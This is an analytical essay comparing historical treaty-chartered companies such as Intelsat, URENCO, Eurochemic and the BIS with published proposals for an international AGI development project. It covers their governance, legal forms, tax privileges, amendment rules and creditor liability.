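# Treaty-chartered companies as templates for an international AI project: Intelsat, URENCO, Eurochemic and others

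## What a treaty-chartered company is

A treaty-chartered company is a business that several governments set up together. It sells goods or services, but it is founded on, or supervised under, an agreement between states. It usually has share capital and a board. Governments have used the form since at least 1930, when several agreed to found the Bank for International Settlements in Basel as a bank with shareholders. They have since used it for communications satellites, uranium enrichment, the reprocessing of nuclear fuel, rockets and airlines. Some writers on AI now propose it for an international project to build advanced AI.

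Lawyers have never settled on a name. Timberg (1952), in *The Corporation as a Technique of International Administration*, called such a venture an "international govcorp", to keep it apart from the private multinational. The Austrian jurist Seidl-Hohenveldern (1987), in *Corporations in and under International Law*, wrote of "common inter-State enterprises", and others speak of international public corporations. The nearest thing to an agreed definition is in the Institute of International Law's *The Law Applicable to Joint International State or Quasi-State Enterprises* (1985), a resolution by a learned society of international lawyers. It has three tests:

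- Two or more states, or bodies that states control, have a dominant part of the capital.
- The enterprise serves a general economic interest and works mainly through private law, meaning ordinary contracts, purchases and sales.
- The enterprise is distinct from the states and bodies that own it.

The term "treaty-chartered company" is looser than the Institute's definition on ownership, because private firms may hold most of the shares, as they now do in the rocket company Arianespace. It is stricter on origins, because the company must rest, directly or indirectly, on an agreement between governments, whereas the Institute would also accept one that public bodies set up among themselves.

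### Three things it resembles

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the standard example of an intergovernmental organisation funded by member contributions. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote in the governing council and pays according to a scale that the council resets every three years based on national income. The laboratory does no military work and makes its results generally available, so non-members can also use the research that members fund.

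The satellite venture Intelsat charged its users. Its permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971, United Nations Treaty Series), required the same rate for everyone making the same type of use. Members contributed capital roughly in proportion to their use and were repaid, with compensation for the use of their money. A laboratory like CERN can continue for as long as governments fund it, while a venture like Intelsat also has to keep its customers. Legal status is less useful for distinguishing the two, because both had legal personality (the capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court in their own name) and Intelsat, like CERN, was legally an intergovernmental organisation.

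An ordinary multinational company needs no treaty. Its founders register it under one country's company law, and each country where it trades regulates it separately. The uranium enricher URENCO is also registered under national law, as an English private limited company since August 1971, and its board answers to the shareholders, according to Urenco's *Governance* page. But a Joint Committee of governments also oversees it, with powers set out in the Treaty of Almelo (UK Government, *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge*, 1970). The committee approves the documents that establish the enterprise, decides every question by unanimous vote, and can issue directives within its remit that the enterprise must carry out. It has no role in daily operations.

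The word "chartered" refers back to an older kind of company, which a legislature created one at a time. Timberg contrasted these companies with modern corporations, which anyone can register for almost any purpose, and thought only the older type could serve as a basis for joint action by governments. In his view, a state that charters a named group for limited purposes and a limited time, and keeps the right to supervise the company and revoke its charter, has delegated some power but no sovereignty. This argument is persuasive for a single state and its own company, but weaker for a company with several governments behind it, since one government acting alone may be unable to revoke what it granted jointly with others.

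The third related arrangement is a contract between national firms. If two state-owned engineering companies agree to share a factory, their contract binds them but not their governments, and it cannot set aside the compulsory parts of national law. According to the Institute of International Law, founders may depart from compulsory national rules only where the founding documents are treaties. The convention behind the nuclear fuel company Eurochemic gave it protections that two firms could not have promised each other. Its text, in the Austrian Parliament's *Übereinkommen über die Gründung der Europäischen Gesellschaft für die chemische Aufarbeitung* (1959), freed the company from direct taxes in the host state and protected its property from requisition by officials.

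### Two layers of agreement

Most of these ventures have two founding documents, one between governments and one between shareholders. An invented case shows how they fit together.

Suppose three countries around a bay, Norland, Estmark and Sudria, want a tidal power station that none of them could afford alone. Their governments first sign a treaty that defines the station's purpose, waives customs duties on turbine parts, allows the electricity to cross their borders, and sets up a committee of three ministers. The states bound by the treaty are called its Parties.

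The statutes (or an operating agreement) come next, and their signatories need not be governments. Norland's energy ministry takes its shares directly, while Estmark names its state electricity board to hold its shares and Sudria names a private utility. Together the three put up 200 million in shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so the Sudrian utility pays in 40 million. If the station makes a profit of 10 million and the directors pay all of it out, the utility receives 2 million. The statutes also contain the rules for appointing directors, pricing the electricity and raising more capital.

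The same company can act quickly on some decisions and slowly on others. If a worn turbine needs replacing, the board settles the matter at its next meeting, by a vote that follows the shares. If a fourth country wants to buy electricity, the decision goes to the ministers because it touches foreign policy, and if they decide by unanimity, one refusal will stop it. Extending the customs waiver to batteries means amending the treaty, which is as slow as ordinary diplomacy and may require three parliamentary votes. A good deal therefore depends on which decisions the founders leave to which layer, and a label such as "run as a company" doesn't specify that.

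Intelsat took some care to keep the layers separate. Each state that joined the treaty had to sign the Operating Agreement itself or designate a public or private telecommunications body to sign it. The signer, called the Signatory, held the investment share. The US Signatory was Comsat, a private company that Congress had provided for in 1962. The member states met as the Assembly of Parties every two years, unless the Assembly decided otherwise, to consider matters that concerned them as sovereign states. The Signatories met every year, and a Board of Governors and an executive handled business between meetings. The treaty text published by the United Nations barred each organ from delaying or interfering with another's exercise of its powers, unless the agreements specifically allowed it.

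Eurochemic had the same division, though less neatly. Eight of the twelve governments party to its convention held shares directly. The other four had an atomic energy agency or a company hold the shares, such as the Commissariat à l'Energie Atomique in Paris or Aktiebolaget Atomenergi in Stockholm. At URENCO, two governments each own a third through holding companies, and two utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the German third.

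Seidl-Hohenveldern argued that partner states acting together may disregard the company's own rules for amending its statutes, because they remain masters of the treaty. He allowed for exceptions and thought national constitutional law might require more formality. Still, a private shareholder like the Sudrian utility would be unwise to treat the statutes as full protection against three governments that agree.

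### The ventures

Eight ventures supply most of the evidence on how the form works.

| Venture | Purpose | Founded | Members | Legal form | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Satellites for international telephone and television traffic | 1964, on interim terms; permanent treaty in force 1973 | At first the US, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia; later more than 100 states | International organisation run on a commercial basis | Private company since 2001 |
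| URENCO | Enriching uranium with gas centrifuges | Treaty 1970, company 1971 | UK, Netherlands, West Germany | English private limited company under a committee of governments | Still operating |
| Eurochemic | Reprocessing used nuclear fuel; training specialists | Convention 1957, company 1959 | Twelve European governments in the convention | Share company under a convention, with the host state's law filling gaps | Operations ended in 1975 |
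| Arianespace | Selling launches on Ariane rockets | 1980 | French space agency and European aerospace firms, with their governments behind them | French company, alongside a declaration by governments | Still operating; ArianeGroup holds most of the shares |
| SAS | Scandinavian airline | 1946 | Denmark, Norway, Sweden | At first a consortium of three national airlines | Still flying, with new owners since 2024 |
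| East African Airways | Regional airline | 1946 | Kenya, Uganda, Tanganyika (later Tanzania) | Jointly owned public corporation | Collapsed in 1977 |
| Air Afrique | Shared airline for newly independent states | 1961 | At first eleven French-speaking African states | Company created by treaty | Liquidated in 2002 |
| Gulf Air | Regional airline | 1950 as a private firm; joint state airline from 1974 | Bahrain, Qatar, Oman, Abu Dhabi | Company jointly owned by four governments | Bahrain sole owner since 2007 |

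Three entries need qualification. The Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels* lists thirteen signatory countries for Eurochemic, one more than the convention itself. Intelsat's treaty remained in force after privatisation, and the amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) left a small intergovernmental body in place to supervise the private company. SAS, the Scandinavian airline, is the loosest fit, because in its early decades it was close to a contract between national firms. Timberg still cited it in 1952, when he could find almost no other case of governments using a company for joint business.

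### The AI terms, and the question of speed

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers produce it in a training run, a very large computation that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until it performs well. This takes computing power, or "compute", supplied by specialised chips running in data centres for weeks or months. Most of the talk of pooling money comes from the cost of this compute. The research group Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if the trend holds (*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, 2026).

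A training run produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a centrifuge still has to build centrifuges, which is hard.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as people can. Definitions vary, even within one organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the most capable humans on essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The 2026 paper drops the restriction to cognitive tasks and adds that the AI must also be cheaper than the people it replaces, which is a much harder standard to meet. The definition would matter in a treaty. In that paper's draft treaty, the founding terms are provisional,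 and permanent ones are due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. An expert committee would rule, if necessary, on whether AGI had arrived.

People who think about AI usually compare a joint project to CERN or to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Forethought adds Intelsat to the list because AGI is likely to have mainly commercial uses, and a company has ready ways to charge customers and repay investors. The other attraction is speed. The United States committed itself by law to a global satellite system in August 1962, the first Intelsat agreements followed in August 1964, and the satellites reached every continent in 1969. Timberg had predicted that the staff of a govcorp could act on standing authority, whereas diplomats have to refer back to their capitals whenever the other side makes a new move. But a company that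 is founded quickly won't necessarily decide quickly, and a board of shareholders may be no faster than a committee of states when most of the shareholders are those same states. Intelsat's fast start also owed much to a small circle of negotiators, a large American lead in the technology, and a decision to leave the hard questions for later, none of which comes from being a company. Forethought's 2026 paper concedes that an international project could be more bureaucratic than a purely American government one and could therefore fall behind competitors. A rival proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave the work to ordinary corporations with shareholders in many countries, and argues that this model's advantage over an Intelsat-style body is greatest if AGI is near.

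## Deciding what an AI venture would be for

Governments could found a joint AI company to build AGI before anyone else and to stop others from building it. They could also found one to split the cost of chips and electricity, to make sure their industries never lose access to good models, or to collect part of the profits. A treaty could list all four aims, but the aims require different members and powers.

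| Purpose | Members it can't do without | Powers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Build AGI first and alone | The United States, and the countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines | Restricting other developers' training runs, inspecting data centres, rewarding or punishing outsiders |
| Pool allied money and chips | Countries with capital, chip factories, spare electricity or researchers | Borrowing, ordering chips years ahead, choosing sites |
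| Give members assured access | Countries that fear losing American or Chinese models | Running models on members' own soil, on terms that no single member can cancel |
| Share profits | Anyone with money to invest | Issuing shares, paying dividends, resisting seizure |

Some of these aims conflict. A company that wants a monopoly on AGI should have few members, because each one adds a place where a spy can steal the weights, but a company that guarantees access becomes more useful as it serves more countries. Shareholders who invested for dividends won't welcome a long pause for safety testing. And a venture in which the United States has the deciding vote offers little protection to a country whose main fear is that the United States will one day cut it off.

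Intelsat's purpose even determined the type of satellite it used. The telephone company AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which were closer to ready and suited the busy routes between America and Europe but needed expensive ground stations. The US government wanted to reach developing countries, and its military wanted ground stations simple enough to move, so the government pushed for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Forethought infers that the founders of an AI venture could also steer the technology by funding safe and useful applications and prohibiting dangerous ones.

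### Intelsat for AGI

Proposals for joint AI development had been published by 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager et al., 2023) included a proposal for a public-private "Frontier AI Collaborative" to extend access to advanced models to countries that lack it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed giving one international body the sole right to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else.

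Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill made the case for Intelsat as a model for an AI project in Forethought's 2025 paper. Their main evidence is that the United States could have gone ahead without partners. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the 1964 agreements, investors wanted more shares than it had to sell, and the Europeans had considered threatening a rival system but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. The United States still chose a joint venture, which largely worked and held a near-monopoly on international satellite traffic for over a decade. Hadshar and MacAskill think an AI venture could bring the United States allied talent and resources, more influence over how AI develops elsewhere, and greater legitimacy. Allies would get the technology and some say over it.

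How much of this applies to an AI venture depends on why the United States shared Intelsat with other countries. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled, and it needed ground stations built on foreign soil. An AI developer can serve foreign customers over the internet without asking their governments to build anything. The United States would therefore need another reason to share an AI venture, and the best candidate is the supply of chips.

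Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge four differences between satellites and AGI, including chips. In the 1960s the United States needed foreign agreement on radio frequencies and ground stations, but not foreign technology. Today it depends on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. That gives allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964. It could also slow negotiations, since Europe's weak position was part of the reason the Intelsat talks went so fast.

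Another difference is the amount of money involved. The 2025 paper put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. Hadshar and MacAskill expect this to make agreement easier, because even a small share would be valuable. I would accept this if members were only sharing money, but AGI also has much greater military value than a telephone satellite, which is their third difference. Arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from American military systems, and an AI venture would face the same rules with more at stake. Hadshar and MacAskill propose keeping membership small or giving full technical access only to a core group.

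The last difference, the role of government, looks the most damaging to the model. The US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and had a monopoly on the rockets, so no American company could launch a rival system without its help. Private companies now lead AI development and own almost all the specialised chips. A government that wants these companies in a joint venture has to buy, persuade or compel them. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that this makes a project harder to set up, but they don't think any of the four differences makes the model unworkable.

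### A monopoly with terms for outsiders

MacAskill's follow-up, published by Forethought in January 2026, is much more specific. He wants at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, mainly so that the developer can slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it. He also wants no single country to control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The rest of the plan follows from these two aims and his guess about what the US government would accept.

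Under MacAskill's proposal, the founders would be the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply chain. For those four, he suggests the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan, even though it is home to the chipmaker TSMC, because including it as a founder would make China less likely to join later. MacAskill encourages China to join, but as an ordinary member, since he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unfair to most of the world. The United States would hold just over half the votes.

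Members would generally stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty would let a member exceed 10^27 calculations in a training run if the organisation approves and can verify that the model isn't gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. The organisation could move this threshold as algorithms improve.

The organisation would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than build the models itself. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out, and it would own the results. MacAskill acknowledges that this would make AGI arrive sooner, but says he would gladly accept that in return for more control over the final stage of development.

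Countries that stay out but stop training frontier models, and don't attack members, would count as "in good standing". They would receive a share of the equity, cheap but restricted online access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse these terms would lose all AI-related trade. The offer is generous on paper, but the promise about sovereignty is its weak point, since a country that had given up its own AI programme would have little means of punishing a breach. Hadshar and MacAskill themselves listed as an open question whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

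MacAskill's inducements for the United States to sign are shared costs, foreign talent and first call on scarce chips. He also suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, sell to China instead, or start their own programme. He says many of these demands are far outside what is likely today. They become more plausible if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and causes runaway progress. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in that case, but he considers the case itself less likely than the other one he discusses, in which leaders see AI as something like electricity. The argument for joining would then rest mostly on cost.

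### An American project with allies attached

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, allied governments and private firms because of the rising cost of training AI models. Belfield projects that a training run will become about ten times more expensive with each generation of model, from $10–100 million for GPT-4 to $1–10 billion for a GPT-6 and $100 billion to $1 trillion for a GPT-8. The computing cluster would cost roughly ten times as much as the run. At some point, even the largest technology companies would be risking everything on one project.

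Belfield's membership list resembles MacAskill's but adds Taiwan, which makes sense for a project that needs chips more than China's goodwill. The governance is quite different. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by contribution, and expects the United States to reject all three for fear of deadlock or of being outvoted. Allies would instead be consulted, and could complain and, in the end, leave. Belfield compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led combat aircraft programme, in which partner countries pay in, win subcontracts and get limited access while the United States benefits most. Belfield notes that the programme is also notorious for running late and over budget.

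The partners would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one frontier model. If that went well, they would scale up every year or two, and chip makers would sell their newest chips first, and eventually perhaps only, to the partnership. Licensed firms in member countries could have the older chips once the partnership moved on to newer ones. Outside training would not be banned, so a private lab could still train whatever it liked, a generation behind. This is a neat way to get most of a monopoly by controlling a handful of sellers, and no inspector has to decide what counts as a forbidden training run. However, chip makers, or their governments, would have to turn away some of the industry's richest customers.

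Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. These are Belfield's own judgements, and some of the reasoning is good. For example, an American leader would find it hard to secretly plan a surprise move against a rival if allies had to know about the training run. But the safety ranking relies on several governments debating the decisions, and under the terms Belfield thinks likely, only one government would make them. The allies would have to restrain Washington by threatening to leave, and that threat would carry much more weight from the Netherlands than from New Zealand.

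### Middle powers without the United States

Many governments outside the United States and China have a more modest worry about depending on those two countries for AI. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among those attempting "sovereign AI", meaning alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

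*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed plan for doing this jointly. The plan is modelled on Airbus, which France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, built up to compete with Boeing. The paper argues that separate national efforts, such as a $30 million public model or a $500 million public data centre, are too small to challenge the leading labs. Le Chat, the chatbot from France's Mistral, had less than 4 per cent of the French market in July 2025. Governments that back a national champion also risk a foreign firm buying it, as the American chip designer AMD bought Finland's Silo after Silo had benefited from public supercomputers.

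The "Public AI Company" proposed by Tan and colleagues would link existing national labs and firms. It would do the expensive first stage of training, share computing power and sell through a common interface. National bodies would then adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines own and fly the planes that Airbus makes. At first, they would include four labs rather than twenty, and serve existing open models instead of spending $2 billion on a new one. Tan and Jacob Taylor repeated the idea in the Taipei Times (2025).

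Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a similar partnership but is more specific about the product. It argues that high-value industries need AI they can control and rely on, and that countries with strong data protection and courts are well placed to supply it. That seems more promising than trying to build a better general-purpose chatbot than ChatGPT, though American labs could sell reliability too.

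There is less agreement on whether these countries need frontier models of their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that they can't match the United States or China in every layer of the technology and shouldn't try to be self-sufficient. Others want Europe to offer American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks for data centres in exchange for access to their models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that this bargain would deepen dependence. A joint company is an expensive way to get access if contracts are dependable, but if a foreign government can end them, even a second-rate model at home has some value as a fallback.

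In December 2026 seven countries launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI). Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private venture for sovereign AI research. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory that combines publicly funded computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Initial funding exceeds €1 billion and work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Because EFAI is a non-profit, it cannot pay dividends, so its backers must want the research, the access or the independence.

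### Shares instead of a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes a model without a founding treaty. One or more corporations, most likely American, would develop AGI, and almost anybody could invest, including savers, pension funds, foreign governments and even rivals such as China. Each country's share might be capped at 20 per cent. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the company. Bostrom says he is not highly confident in the model, and he regards present arrangements as an imperfect version of it.

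His argument starts with property law, which courts and investors have tested for generations, whereas nobody has tested a treaty for AGI. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to oppose expropriation, and a rival government with a stake in the winner would have somewhat less reason to race or sabotage. Existing labs would accept it more readily than a new public body set over them, and private investors would spare governments the bill. He has an argument from fairness as well. A purely American government project would exclude about 96 per cent of humanity from ownership, while anyone with savings and a brokerage account could buy shares in a listed company. (Many people have neither, as he acknowledges.)

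Defenders of a treaty body can reply that owning shares in a company doesn't entitle a country to its products. Bostrom accepts that Washington might forbid exports of the best models while foreign shareholders went on collecting dividends. He also grants that the company's taxes would go mainly to the host country, and that an official collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation. A treaty can deal with supply, tax and sovereignty in one bargain. Bostrom answers that governments can add treaties once the company exists, but by then the host country would have much less reason to concede anything.

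*Open Global Investment*, an overview of the debate on the forum LessWrong, collects other criticisms. One is that the model relies on secure property rights, which some countries, such as China, lack, and that even the US government may be unable to promise credibly that it won't nationalise the company. Bostrom replies that this affects whether the plan will happen, not whether it is desirable, and cites strong demand for American bonds as a sign that investors still trust the country's commitments. Wei Dai objects that the scheme would reward lab leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom is open to taxing them more, but not at rates near 100 per cent.

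Bostrom's scheme looks better than a treaty body for sharing profits, because it is simpler, closer to what exists and, by his account, quicker to set up. It does much less than a treaty body for a government that wants assured access. Neither the company in his scheme nor one modelled on Intelsat would have a monopoly unless governments also suppressed its competitors.

### The case for building nothing

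All these plans assume that somebody should build AGI, and they differ on who. An opponent can object that a joint project would use public money to build a dangerous technology sooner and put it in fewer hands. MacAskill's own plan supports this objection, since it involves larger training runs and earlier AGI. The drawbacks he lists include abuse of concentrated power, less innovation, and bureaucratic incompetence that leads to AI takeover. Hadshar and MacAskill also allow that centralising AGI development may be both undesirable and avoidable, in which case their model has no use.

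MacAskill defends a monopoly on the grounds that competition is worse, because no company can risk stopping while others are close behind. That works only if the monopolist stops when it should, and its owners would include investors waiting for a return and a government with a majority of the votes and an interest in staying ahead of China. A coalition that can detect and prevent every large training run outside its own project also has most of what it needs to prevent all large training runs. Belfield's paper describes the necessary measures separately, as national regulation, an international inspectorate and an agreement on who may import advanced chips, and governments could adopt all of them without founding a company. The best argument for a joint project is probably political, since the United States might refuse limits that applied to itself but accept limits on everyone else's AI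 if it kept a leading share in the exempt project.

### What the venture would have to match

Comsat raised $200 million when it sold shares in 1964, about $2 billion in today's money. That was more than enough for a first generation of satellites. MacAskill projects a trillion-dollar training run for the end of the decade, which would cost five hundred times what Comsat raised, adjusted for inflation.

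Belfield's lower estimate for 2030 is that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need tens of millions of top-end chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Private companies and investors were already willing to put in tens of billions when Belfield wrote in 2024. Belfield also expects other buyers to have ordered the newest chips before governments finish planning, so even a well-funded venture would have to wait for the next generation.

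EFAI's first billion euros is tiny by comparison. It can pay for good research, and perhaps for adapting open models to European needs, but it isn't enough to compete at the frontier. An American-led venture would have more money and could hire the labs instead of competing with them. Bostrom doubts that the labs would find contract work as attractive as running their own projects, and he is probably right, unless governments also restrict what the labs may do alone.

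Under MacAskill's plan, the founders invest in proportion to their equity. For a trillion-dollar run, the United States would put in more than $500 billion and the other eight founders together at least $150 billion. He concedes that even the first trillion might be politically difficult to raise, and suggests that governments could make part of their contribution without cash, by guaranteeing future chip purchases, commissioning power plants and waiving planning rules.

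## Choosing a legal form

The founders of a joint company can choose from three legal forms. They can set up an international organisation that trades commercially, as Intelsat's members did in their permanent treaty of 1971. They can found a share company by a convention with the company's statutes attached, as governments did for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in 1930, the railway financier Eurofima in 1955 and Eurochemic in 1957. Or they can register an ordinary company in one country and supervise it by treaty, as Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany did with URENCO. The forms differ mainly in how much of the host country's law applies.

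| | Treaty organisation (Intelsat) | Convention company (Eurochemic) | Supervised national company (URENCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which law governs it | The treaty and the operating agreement | The convention, then the statutes, then Belgian law | English company law, alongside the treaty |
| Who can sue it | Member states, through arbitration; outsiders as far as separate immunity agreements allow | Anyone with a claim, but nobody can seize the plant | Anyone with a claim |
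| Does it pay tax | No national income tax or direct property tax in any member state | No direct taxes in Belgium, at first for five years | Yes |
| Who can change its rules | Two-thirds of member states, followed by ratification | Shareholders, with the governments' approval | Shareholders, with the governments' approval on some points |
| Who owes its debts | The organisation, which calls on its Signatories for capital | The company | The company |

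Bargaining power may determine the legal form before legal considerations do. *Back to the Future* (Jakhu, Dasgupta and Freeland, 2020) cites the argument that Intelsat became an intergovernmental organisation, rather than a purely American one, because access to the European market provided leverage against a US monopoly.

### Laws and courts

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) required every member state to give effect to Intelsat's legal personality in its own law. If Intelsat and a member state couldn't settle a legal dispute over the treaty, it went to arbitration. The founders left the question of how far outsiders could sue Intelsat to a separate headquarters agreement with the United States and a protocol among the other members. Each had its own conditions for termination, so in principle Intelsat's immunities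 could lapse while the organisation carried on.

At Eurochemic, Belgian law applied only to matters that the convention and the statutes did not cover. The convention appears in the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention relative à la Constitution* (1958), the bill by which Belgium approved it. It gave the company no general immunity from lawsuits, but it protected the plant and the materials the company needed for its work from seizure. A supplier with an unpaid bill could sue Eurochemic and, with a court order, take money from its bank account. The company's premises and archives were inviolable, except to officials enforcing court rulings or the rules on public health and accidents.

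That exception deserves more attention. Governments had agreed to put a plant containing plutonium in a Belgian town and gave it strong protection from the Belgian state, but they left Belgian safety inspectors free to enter.

URENCO has no such special status. It can sue and be sued like any other English company, and its directors have the ordinary duties. Urenco explains that the Companies Act 2006 requires them to act in the way they think most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, while having regard to employees, suppliers, the environment and other matters. This makes it difficult for a government to have its company hold back for the sake of security. A director whom the Dutch government favours cannot simply put Dutch policy ahead of the company's interests, so the government has to pursue its policy through the Joint Committee. That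 is one reason to have a committee as well as shares.

### Tax, and the price of privileges

Intelsat needed broad tax relief because any of its members around the world might have taxed its income. All of them exempted it from national income tax and direct national property tax, and from customs duties on satellites and parts for the global system. The treaty also provided for the United States, as host, to exempt foreign Signatories from tax on what they earned from Intelsat there. This exemption did not cover Comsat, the American Signatory.

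Eurochemic's relief was narrower. The company still paid charges for public services such as roads, and its staff paid tax on their salaries. Most of the tax and customs privileges ran out after five years unless the participating governments agreed unanimously to extend them. The Belgian government told parliament that the privileges suited an experimental period, and that the time limit would protect other businesses doing similar work without the privileges. The convention's preamble states that the privileges set no precedent for later joint ventures.

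The drawback of privileges is that legislatures usually have to approve them. Belgium's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, gave four reasons why parliament had to vote on the Eurochemic convention. The convention cost the treasury money, could bind individual Belgians (for example, by expropriating their land), granted immunities, and created a company to which Belgian company law applied only secondarily. Governments signed the convention in December 1957, and the Belgian bill reached parliament a year later. The convention could not take effect until Belgium had ratified it and the ratifying countries accounted for 80 per cent of the share capital.

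Eurofima's founders signed its convention in October 1955 and began applying it provisionally in March 1956, more than three years before it entered into force, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the establishment of "Eurofima"*. Registering an ordinary national company is quicker still, but the other steps are not. URENCO still needed a treaty, and another with the United States in 1992 before it could take classified information there for a new plant.

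### Changing the rules

A company that will last for decades has to be able to amend its statutes, and the founders have to decide whether one unhappy government can prevent it. Under Intelsat's treaty it could not. An amendment needed two-thirds of the member states voting in the Assembly of Parties, and then ratification by either of two groups:

- two-thirds of all member states, holding at least two-thirds of the investment shares
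- 85 per cent of all member states, whatever their shares

Members holding more than a third of the shares could block the first route but not the second. Once in force, an amendment bound every remaining member, including states that had voted against it. It had to take effect between eight and eighteen months after the Assembly's vote, and it failed if the ratifications came too late to meet that deadline.

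Eurochemic's governments sat in a body called the Special Group, and the majority they needed depended on the subject. They could propose solutions to legal difficulties by simple majority. Most changes to the statutes needed three-quarters of the members, as did any change of capital that altered the balance between shareholders. Changes to the company's purpose, seat, voting rules, board or patent rules needed unanimity, as did new plants and contracts to treat fuel from countries outside the venture. Any director or shareholder could also take a dispute about fuel treatment, research spending or access to research results directly to the Special Group, which decided it by three-quarters and whose decision bound the company. The Belgian government described the result as a company with the drive and money of private business, in which states kept the decisions that went beyond management.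 This fairly describes the aim, although Eurochemic needed unanimity for more decisions than a business usually does.

Eurofima has a lighter arrangement. It borrows on the capital markets to finance trains, and its shareholders are national railways. There are 26 shareholders in 25 member states, and the German and French railways hold 22.6 per cent each, according to Railway Gazette's *European Company for the Financing of Railroad Rolling Stock*. The shareholders amend the statutes themselves. They changed one article three times between 1962 and 1970, according to *Verdrag nopens de oprichting van de „Eurofima”* (1970) in the Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad. In October 2025 they voted to give the company an unlimited life, simplify its share classes and let it finance metros and trams. Governments then had three months to object, according to *Eurofima approves amendments to statutes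 at extraordinary meeting* (2025). A government that doesn't reply is treated as consenting, so a ministry can't delay a change by failing to answer.

Private investors in a treaty-chartered company can lose their shares if its rules change, as happened at the BIS. Switzerland gave the bank a charter with the force of law in 1930 and promised the other founding governments not to alter it without their agreement. Private investors held some of the shares, about 14 per cent by the end of the century. In January 2001 the bank changed its statutes and forced them all to sell at 16,000 Swiss francs a share. Some went to arbitration in The Hague. The arbitrators ruled that the bank was entitled to take back the shares but had paid too little, and they raised the price by about half. Anyone who buys shares in a treaty-chartered AI company should expect the same risk, and would want the founding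 documents to include a rule for valuing the shares.

### Who pays when the money runs out

The International Tin Council was an intergovernmental organisation in London that tried to keep the price of tin stable. Its manager bought tin when the price was low, partly with borrowed money, and sold it when the price was high. In October 1985 the Council ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers. Its members, which were Britain, 22 other states and the European Economic Community, were all able to pay.

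The creditors asked the English courts to wind up the Council like an insolvent company, but the judges refused because the insolvency laws did not extend to an organisation of states. The creditors also sued the member states directly. In *J. H. Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry* (1989), the House of Lords held that the Council was a separate legal person that had made the contracts in its own name, so its members did not owe its debts. The creditors also asked for a receiver to pursue any claims the Council had against its members. The courts refused this too, because any such claims rested on a treaty they had no power to enforce. The member governments settled in 1990 for £182.5 million, a fraction of the losses.

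An ordinary company's shareholders would also have escaped liability, but its creditors would have had a liquidator, published accounts and an orderly sale of the assets. The Tin Council borrowed as a company would, but its legal immunity left its creditors without these protections when it failed.

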